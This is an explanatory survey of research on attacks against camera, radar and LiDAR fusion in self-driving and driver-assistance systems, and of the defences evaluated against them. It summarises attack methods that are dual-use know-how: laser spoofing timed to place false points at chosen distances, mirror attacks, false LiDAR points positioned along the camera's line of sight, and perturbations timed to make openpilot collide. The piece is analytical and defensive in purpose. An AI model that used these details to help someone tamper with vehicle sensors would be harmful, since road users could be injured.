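In the example, e is 2.5 with the correct standard deviation and 6.7 with the false one. A system that raises an alarm above 2 would catch both. But e would be the same if the camera were right and the radar wrong, so identifying the faulty sensor takes further evidence, such as a prediction from earlier frames. If the car was 21 m away a tenth of a second ago and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the car should now be 20 m away, which matches the radar's reading rather than the camera's 30 m. This helps only if the earlier distance was correct.

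### Attacks on five camera-radar systems

Most fusion networks learn how to combine their inputs, so they don't have to follow the formula above. In October 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested how five of them respond when one input is wrong. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in three dimensions, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN produce depth maps. All five use mid-level or late fusion, because the researchers found no early-fusion system with public code.

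They altered nuScenes recordings with eight camera attacks: three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a simulated extra lens. The table gives each depth network's mean absolute error (the average difference from the reference depth) at the weakest and strongest settings. The paper gives no unit, but the values are presumably in metres.

| Camera attack | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|
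| None | 0.83 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.01 → 1.91 | 4.00 → 10.53 | 3.06 → 4.68 |
| Median blur | 1.15 → 2.43 | 5.52 → 10.14 | 3.33 → 5.04 |
| Bilateral blur | 0.95 → 1.99 | 3.05 → 5.80 | 2.93 → 4.17 |
| Vertical motion blur | 1.23 → 2.28 | 7.16 → 10.42 | 4.87 → 10.33 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 1.20 → 1.90 | 5.02 → 9.11 | 3.52 → 5.36 |
| Radial motion blur | 1.67 → 2.85 | 8.40 → 9.86 | 5.00 → 6.05 |
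| Rotational motion blur | 1.87 → 2.42 | 7.06 → 9.03 | 8.73 → 10.80 |
| Extra lens | 1.10 → 1.75 | 3.84 → 7.74 | 3.17 → 4.20 |

The paper lists two unlabelled sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower clean error. The paper's text also reports that the weakest vertical blur raised depth error by 251%, but this is true only of Cam&mmWave. The same blur raised DORN's error by 104% and RC-PDA's by 48%.

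The three radar attacks changed the measured ranges, removed points or added false ones. The next table shows the strongest setting of each. The clean errors differ slightly from those in the camera tests, so each result is best compared with the first row of its own table.

| Radar attack | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| Range error of 200% | 1.07 | 2.31 | 2.64 |
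| 70% of points removed | 0.92 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| 50% more points, all false | 0.91 | 2.07 | 2.29 |

The worst radar attack raised the error by 13% to 21%. Even the weakest Gaussian blur raised it by a larger percentage on every network.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the networks use each sensor. An image has information at every pixel, while radar supplies only a few scattered points, so the networks rely mainly on image features. They also discard radar points that do not match the image well and give less weight to doubtful ones. This filtering limits the harm from false radar points, but it can also reject correct ones when the image is wrong. The removal test supports this explanation, because losing 70% of the radar points raised the error by only 2% to 4%. Networks that rely so little on radar can make little use of it to correct for a blurred image.

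Camera attacks also harmed the detectors more than radar attacks did, cutting their mean average precision by up to about a quarter, compared with at most 8% for radar. The camera figure may understate the damage, because nuScenes recordings cover all sides of the vehicle and the attacks altered only the front camera. Under several different blurs, both detectors' scores levelled off at about 75% of the clean score, as one would expect if the front view had become useless and the other views still worked.

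These tests attacked one sensor at a time, mostly with generic distortions, and none of the attacks was optimised against a fusion network. An attacker might do more damage by optimising the image, or by placing false radar points where the camera already showed an object. The severity of a blur also cannot be equated with a percentage of false radar points. The paper does not include camera-only versions of the networks, so it does not show how much the radar helped.

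### Camera attacks on camera-LiDAR systems

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares camera-only, LiDAR-only and fused versions of one object detector. On clean recordings from Waymo's driving dataset, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. The fused versions were usually also more robust when an attack changed one sensor's data. Early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion against changes to the whole image, but had almost no advantage against the other attacks.

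Training the fused detectors on attacks against one sensor sometimes made them less robust to attacks on the other, and training on both kinds of attack together helped only slightly.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. They first optimised a perturbation together with a mask that showed which parts of the image affected detection most. The sensitive areas lay mainly on the objects in four detectors, but covered the whole scene, including the road, in BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT.

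A simulated patch on the road reduced mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 on BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 on BEVFusion-MIT. It changed the other four detectors' scores by less than 2%. A patch on the target object worked on all six, lowering the average detection score by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156. The camera-only detector's score fell by 90% in the same test, so LiDAR offered only a little protection.

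The LiDAR data still contained correct points from these objects, but the detectors missed them because the altered image features had corrupted the combined features. In their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people and a printed patch in a scene arranged like one in nuScenes. They then replaced 30 of the dataset's front-camera images with the photographs and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The patch reduced the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The printed patch therefore still worked when photographed, but no vehicle recorded camera and LiDAR data together during the attack. The experiments measured detection, so they do not show how far the attack would shift an estimated distance.

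### False LiDAR returns

LiDAR is also vulnerable, because its receiver cannot distinguish an echo from other light of the right wavelength that arrives during detection. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes this weakness as the basis for laser attacks on ranging.

To create a false point, an attacker detects the LiDAR's pulse and fires a laser back at the scanner. If the attacker's laser is 25 m away and fires immediately, the point appears at 25 m, and waiting another 33 nanoseconds moves it to 30 m. To create a point nearer than the laser, the attacker has to predict the next pulse, which is possible if the scanner fires at regular intervals. In hardware tests on a 16-beam Velodyne scanner, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) produced false points at all 16 vertical angles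 and across 8 degrees horizontally, from more than 10 m away.

Newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), this makes it harder to inject a chosen shape, but an attacker can still remove objects. One method floods the receiver with pulses much faster than the scanner emits them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as almost random noise. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested removal attacks on a real vehicle running Autoware driving software, at 5 km/h on a closed private road at night.

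Mirror attacks need no laser or timing equipment. In outdoor tests at under 8 km/h, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used one mirror to hide a traffic cone from a LiDAR and another to redirect pulses towards a roadside structure. If a mirror stands 10 m ahead and the structure is 6 m from the mirror, the scanner registers a point 16 m straight ahead. A pulse signature should not prevent this, because the returning light is the scanner's own.

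A camera can expose a crude LiDAR attack that adds false points to an empty part of the road, because nothing in the image matches them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that such points generally fooled three fusion systems less than 5% of the time in simulation. A fourth system was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

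They then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. The image still shows a car in that direction, and a single camera cannot measure its distance, so the two sensors appear to agree. In one example, the car was 25 m away and had 238 real LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points about 7 m behind it made the fusion system report the car at the false position. This attack altered only the LiDAR data, but it caused the kind of distance error that other attackers try to produce with a patch.

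Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million variations on KITTI scenes. For nearly every target car 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination of point count and position created a false object. This is the attacker's best case across many attempts, not the success rate of a single attempt. In their hardware test, they used a laser to inject points behind a real car and move them nearer and farther. This showed that the laser can place the points, but the success rates come from simulation.

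False points can also hide a car. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used the weights of the fusion detector MVX-Net to optimise points above the roofs of cars in KITTI recordings. The attack allowed at most one point per laser ray and kept to the scanner's fixed vertical angles. It hid 39% of the cars with 20 points and 99% with 200. The study did not inject the points with a real laser.

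How well these attacks work depends on how much the fusion system relies on LiDAR. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, a removal attack affects the final detections only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. A system that relied mainly on its camera would resist these attacks better but be more exposed to attacks on the image.

### One phantom for two sensors

An attacker who controls both sensors' inputs can produce false readings that match. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan simulated an infrared projection that shows the camera a pedestrian or car, together with laser or electromagnetic interference that gives the LiDAR matching points. They chose a location 20 to 40 m ahead, inserted a cluster of LiDAR points there, and pasted the object's picture at the corresponding place in the camera image.

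The detector reported the phantom in 342 of 400 KITTI scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. In the worked example, the check would miss a coordinated attack that made both sensors read 30 m, because the readings would agree.

The experiment is weaker evidence against fusion than its 85.5% success rate suggests. Khan and Hasan describe their target as an early-fusion system built on PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as a LiDAR-only detector. They report no test with only the false points or only the false picture. The false LiDAR points alone might therefore have caused most of the detections, so the success rate cannot be attributed to agreement between the sensors.

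They also did not build any of the attack hardware. On a real road, both false signals would have to arrive within the same processing cycle, which lasts about 100 milliseconds for a 10 Hz scanner. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in that time, so the attacker would have to keep correcting the aim of both devices. Sunlight could also wash out the projection.

### Correcting the distance when sensors disagree

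Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, built a system that leaves the camera's distance alone until LiDAR contradicts it. Their depth camera supplies a distance d, and a calibrated LiDAR reading ℓ serves as the comparison. The size of the disagreement sets a weight between 0 and 1:

w = clip((|d − ℓ| − τ_low)/(τ_high − τ_low), 0, 1)^γ.

Below the lower threshold τ_low, w is 0 and the camera's distance passes through unchanged. Above τ_high, w is 1. The exponent γ controls how quickly the weight grows between them. The output is

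(1 − w)d + w(d + Δ),

where Δ is a correction from a small network. That network receives the current camera reading and a short-term forecast from Chronos, an existing model for predicting time series.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 m and 0.6 m, γ is 1, the camera gives 3.0 m and LiDAR gives 2.5 m. The disagreement of 0.5 m sets the weight w to 0.75. If the network proposes a correction of −0.4 m, the output is 2.7 m. The LiDAR reading affects only the weight. The researchers had tried converting LiDAR range directly into the camera's distance, but the results were unstable because the two sensors measure the scene differently and locating the object adds noise.

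The system relies less on vehicle motion than its description suggests. A training penalty encourages the estimated distance to an obstacle to shrink in line with the vehicle's speed, but adding it to the other training terms reduced the error only from 0.366 to 0.362. The live disagreement check does not use motion.

The researchers recorded 67,821 samples indoors with a Quanser QCar 2, a small research vehicle travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. They then added false offsets, low confidence values and gaps to the depth data. The table gives the root mean square error against the unaltered camera depth, presumably in metres.

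| Method | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACF correction | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.323 |
| NHITS forecast | 0.144 | 0.300 | 0.498 |
| Chronos forecast | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Extended Kalman filter | – | – | 0.450 |
| LiDAR alone | – | – | 0.600 |

Tsai and colleagues report an error reduction of up to 35%. This matches the improvement over the forecasting methods, and they do not tabulate the error of the attacked camera without correction. The improvement over the Kalman filter, a standard way of smoothing measurements over time, was 28%. They measure error against the clean camera reading rather than the true distance.

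In live tests, the vehicle had to stop at a stop sign. It stopped in time in all 30 trials without an attack, in 5 of 30 when a patch covered the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds, and in 24 of 30 with the patch and the correction. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the attack lasted 3 seconds. The patch hid the sign from an object detector, which interrupted the distance signal instead of shifting it. It had to cover at least 90% of the sign. The patch appeared only after the detector had found the sign, which suggests that software added it to the video, although the paper calls it physical.

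The design also assumes that the camera is the faulty sensor. If an attacker changes the LiDAR reading, the disagreement rises and the system starts to alter a correct camera distance. The paper does not test this case.

### Trained fusion, cross-checks and fallback

A fusion network trained for accuracy learns whichever combination of sensors works best on ordinary recordings. If the camera is reliable in nearly all of them, the network can learn to depend on it without learning to handle incorrect images. Wang and colleagues trained their detectors from scratch because a network already trained on photographs might similarly make too little use of LiDAR. Their results show that adding a sensor often makes attacks harder, but this protection is a by-product of the training and varies widely between networks.

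An explicit cross-check can limit the damage more predictably if each sensor produces its own distance. In the worked example with correct standard deviations, an alarm threshold of 2 allows the camera and radar distances to differ by up to 8 m. The camera has only 10% of the total weight, so an undetected error moves the fused distance by at most 0.8 m if the radar is exact. With the false standard deviation of 0.5 m, the permitted difference shrinks to 3 m, but the camera's weight grows to 80%, so the fused distance can move by up to 2.4 m.

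The threshold also causes false alarms. If both sensors' errors follow a normal distribution, about 1.1% of clean measurements would exceed it. At ten measurements per second, that is about seven alarms a minute if the errors are independent. Requiring the disagreement to persist for several frames would remove most of them but slow the response.

Checking a sensor against one that works on a different principle can be effective. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected moving patterns of false points to disrupt LiDAR-based SLAM. They report that comparing the SLAM position estimates with motion calculated from inertial sensors detected the attack and reduced the drift. A laser aimed at the LiDAR does not affect a gyroscope, so the attacker would need a second kind of attack to defeat this check.

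After an alarm, the vehicle still needs a distance estimate it can safely act on. It could use the nearer of the two readings, which protects against attacks that make a car seem too far away. But an attacker could then trigger braking by creating a phantom object in either sensor's readings. The vehicle could instead switch to the more reliable sensor, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes separate camera-only, radar-dominant and fused pathways for this. The researchers have not built or tested this design. Its radar pathway would also have to work from a few scattered points, without the image that all five networks in their tests mainly relied on.

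## From a wrong distance to a wrong driving action

A wrong depth map matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. The error must pass through the software that detects objects, tracks them, plans the vehicle's motion and applies the brakes, and each step can shrink or enlarge it. Most attack studies do not follow the error as far as the vehicle's actions. *APARATE*, for example, infers a possible collision from the predicted distance without simulating a vehicle.

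### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 13.4 m/s, or about 30 mph. Its system takes t = 0.5 s to apply the brakes, which then slow the car at a = 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

vt + v²/(2a) = 6.7 + 15.0 = 21.7 m.

Now suppose the system overestimates every distance by 30% and starts to brake when its estimate reaches 21.7 m. The obstacle is then only 21.7/1.3 = 16.7 m away. The car travels 6.7 m before the brakes act, which leaves 10.0 m, and it hits the obstacle at

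√(v² − 2a × 10.0) = 7.7 m/s,

or about 17 mph.

The example assumes a level road, a constant 30% error, no steering and full braking as soon as the delay ends. It also assumes that the system brakes at the last possible moment. If it started braking at an estimated 28.2 m, the true distance would be 21.7 m and the car would just stop in time. A depth error that causes a crash in one vehicle can therefore be harmless in another that brakes earlier.

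Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can use the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the software calculates the closing speed from successive distance estimates, a constant 30% overestimate increases both numbers by the same factor and cancels out. At a true distance of 20 m, the time to collision is 1.5 s with or without the error. If the software uses wheel speed instead, the error raises the calculated time to 1.9 s. A fixed 6 m error does not cancel out with either method, because it changes the distance but not the closing speed.

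### Between the depth map and the brakes

The software has to detect an obstacle as well as estimate its distance. It can detect the obstacle in the image and read the distance from the depth map, or use the predicted depth to detect objects in three dimensions. A wrong depth map can make a 3D detector miss a car, as in the road test by Cheng and colleagues. The planner would then have no detected car to brake for, but the test did not include planning.

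Tracking combines measurements from many frames, which reduces the effect of brief errors. A simple tracker might move its distance estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. A 6 m error in one frame then shifts the estimate by 1.2 m, and the shift fades over the following frames. If the error lasts for ten frames, which is half a second at 20 frames per second, the estimate is off by 5.4 m, or 89% of the error.

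A distance error that persists as the car approaches is much more dangerous than a larger, intermittent one. A patch on the vehicle ahead stays in view, whereas the errors caused by a scratched lens may come and go with the light.

Attacks that succeed against one component can fail against the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Ningfei Wang and others in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time. These attacks could still fail to change the vehicle's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were included.

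### Driving in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions determine what its sensors record next, so the test includes the consequences of an error. Zhou and colleagues tested their lens attack this way in the CARLA simulator. The simulated car stopped behind a fire truck without the attack, but braked too late and crashed when the attack was applied.

In this simulation, the researchers edited the simulator's true depth map in the area covered by the lens and sent the result to the planning and control software, without using a depth network. The test shows that this software can crash the car when it receives a false distance, but not that the lens would produce that distance. The researchers also report only one example and give no crash rate.

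A general driving score can hide which kind of failure a depth attack caused. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on end-to-end driving systems in CARLA, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes the route after one such collision and a car that gets stuck 60% of the way along without hitting anything both score 60. Counting collisions and needless stops separately is more informative for depth attacks.

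Two studies report collision rates for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai that drivers can install in existing cars. Openpilot estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images and uses that estimate to control acceleration and braking. Its network estimates this distance directly, unlike the depth networks described so far.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, altered the camera images before they reached openpilot's network. They are a different team from the one behind the lens attack. Their method starts when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap is shorter than a safe limit of about 2 to 3 seconds. It changes pixels on that vehicle to increase its estimated distance gradually, because a sudden jump would be easier to detect. As the vehicle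 moves in the image, the program moves and resizes the existing perturbation instead of starting again.

They simulated each attack 1,000 times, with the car travelling at 60 mph towards a slower vehicle 75 m ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The last two columns include a simulated driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem, along with limits on the car's acceleration.

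| Attack | No safeguards | Driver, with AEB off or using altered images | Driver, with AEB using its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard gradient attack, five steps | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised attack at random times | 3.5% | – | – |
| Optimised attack at chosen times | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

Timing mattered as much as the pattern. The same optimisation caused almost no collisions when it ran at random moments, when there was often no vehicle close enough to hit. The 82.6% collision rate also depended on the simulated driver, who reacted only when the average change to the attacked pixels exceeded 15%. With a threshold of 1%, the rate fell to 20.4%, and with 0.5% it fell to zero.

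Zhou and colleagues added a simulated radar to openpilot. Combining its readings with the camera's reduced the distance error but did not prevent the simulated collisions. They suggest that the fusion filter is vulnerable to errors smaller than its assumed noise level, and the attack was designed to stay within that range.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version of openpilot in another simulator. They added errors directly to the estimated distance instead of using a patch: 10 m when the vehicle ahead was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m, and 38 m within 20 m. These values came from the study by Zhou and colleagues, so they represent altered camera data more than a printed pattern.

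Without safeguards, all the attacked runs ended in an accident. Openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The next table shows how many accidents each safeguard prevented during the distance attack.

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| AEB using the altered distance | 19% |
| Driver reacting after 2.5 s | 40% |
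| Driver, command limits and AEB using the altered distance | 51% |
| AEB using an independent sensor | 100% |

The 40% is uncertain, because the accident rates listed for the same test add up to 52%, which would mean the driver prevented 48%. With a reaction time of 1 second, the driver prevented 53%.

These simulations are a poor model of an actual patch for two reasons. When the true distance falls below 20 m, the reported distance jumps from about 35 m to 58 m. A real vehicle cannot move like that, so a check for implausible motion could reject the reading. Openpilot also stopped detecting the vehicle ahead at about 2 m and accelerated, which contributed to the collisions.

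Both studies found that AEB works much better with its own source of distance data. With that source, it prevented every accident in Chen and colleagues' distance attacks, but only about half of the collisions in Zhou and colleagues'. The reason for the gap is unclear because the studies used different speeds, simulators and versions of openpilot.

### Tests on real vehicles

Zhou and colleagues also tested their attack on a Lexus NX running openpilot. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another car, the altered images increased the estimated distance by 16.2 m on average. On the road, they gave the altered images to a second copy of the network, and its estimates were 15.3 m too high on average.

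For the crash test, they built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear, and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed to about 5 mph and followed the mock car at a safe distance. With the attack, it drove into the mock car even though AEB was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact.

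In this test, altered images led to a wrong distance estimate and then a collision in a full-size car. The test does not provide a collision rate, and the attacker needed access to the camera feed. It also does not show that a printed patch would have the same effect or that other driver-assistance systems would respond the same way.

The 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues used small research vehicles travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. A network predicted a point to steer towards from images of the road, without estimating depth. Each attack had ten runs of 13 seconds and was active for the last eight seconds of each run. The table shows how far the steering value moved from its normal average, in the vehicle's own steering units.

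| Condition | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | No drop |
| One-step pixel attack | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Ten-step pixel attack | 0.419 | 68.5% |

The projected lines, the only physical attack in the table, changed the steering about as much as the one-step attack and required no access to the software. The ten-step result is harder to interpret because calculating the attack severely slowed the vehicle's own computer, so some of the steering error may come from delayed control. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures, collisions or the vehicle's true path. Neither these experiments nor the RACF tests, in which a patch interrupted the detection of a stop sign, linked a shifted distance to a crash.

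Tests on commercial drones show more directly that a physical pattern can cause a wrong movement. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella, printed with a pattern, that a person can open while a camera drone follows them. The pattern makes the drone come closer, and in demonstrations commercial drones were captured or crashed. The attack targets the software that tracks a person in the image, so it does not show that a depth network would fail in the same way. In the DoubleStar tests, by contrast, projected light created false stereo distances that stopped a commercial drone in flight.

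### Projected figures and a painted wall

A driver-assistance system can also mistake a flat, projected image for a real, three-dimensional object. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) summarises research by Nassi and others on these "phantom attacks", in which attackers project pedestrians or road signs onto the vehicle's surroundings.

Such a reaction can occur without a wrong depth map. An object detector might recognise the pedestrian's shape and trigger the brakes even if a depth network correctly predicted a flat road. A projected speed limit sign works without any distance error, as long as the system reads the sign and accepts it. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to record the system's distance estimates during the test.

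In March 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober ran the best-known test with a painted scene. He drove a Tesla Model Y towards a foam wall painted to look like the road beyond it. The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports that the Tesla went through the wall without slowing down. The car also failed Rober's tests in fog and heavy rain. A Lexus with LiDAR avoided a collision in all six tests.

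Viewers disputed whether Tesla's Autopilot was on. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that it was active but disengaged less than a second before the crash. According to NDTV, Rober released raw footage and said that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, although he was not touching the pedals.

The disengagement came too late to explain the crash. At 30 frames per second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, so at 40 mph the car would have been about 10 m from the wall when Autopilot disengaged. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, the car would have needed about 36 m to stop, so Autopilot should have started braking well before it disengaged.

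Another objection concerned the software. ZME Science notes that Rober tested Autopilot, which requires the driver to stay attentive, and not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) also criticises Rober for accelerating the car manually to about 40 mph and engaging Autopilot at the last moment. The site is strongly pro-Tesla, so its account of the dispute should be read with caution.

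Another YouTube presenter, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD on two Teslas. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes the results as mixed. Tesla Oracle reports that a Model Y with an older computer and version 12 of the software failed, while the car with version 13 passed. The failure shows that a painted wall could fool FSD, but because the two cars differed in both software and hardware, the test cannot show which difference mattered.

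Neither Rober's crash nor Paul's failed run shows that a depth network caused the error. The software might have estimated depths that matched an open road, as depth networks do with some pictures in laboratory tests. It might instead have estimated the wall's distance correctly but failed to classify it as an obstacle, or the planner might have ignored it. A plain wall of the same size would be a useful control, because if the car also hit that wall, the painting would not be the main problem.

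### Incidents outside tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Rober's crash in its AI incident monitor as a hazard, not an incident. The entry, OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), explains that the wall was a test object and nobody was hurt, but that a similar failure on the road could plausibly cause harm. The entry classifies a reported event without a technical investigation, and it does not identify which part of the software failed.

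The attack studies and the coverage of the wall test describe no confirmed case of someone maliciously altering a vehicle's distance estimates on a public road, and no regulator's finding that a camera's wrong distance estimate caused a crash. This is weak evidence that such attacks have never happened, because some, such as a scratched lens, would be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators would need the recorded images and the vehicle's distance estimates from the seconds before a crash to tell an attack from an ordinary error.
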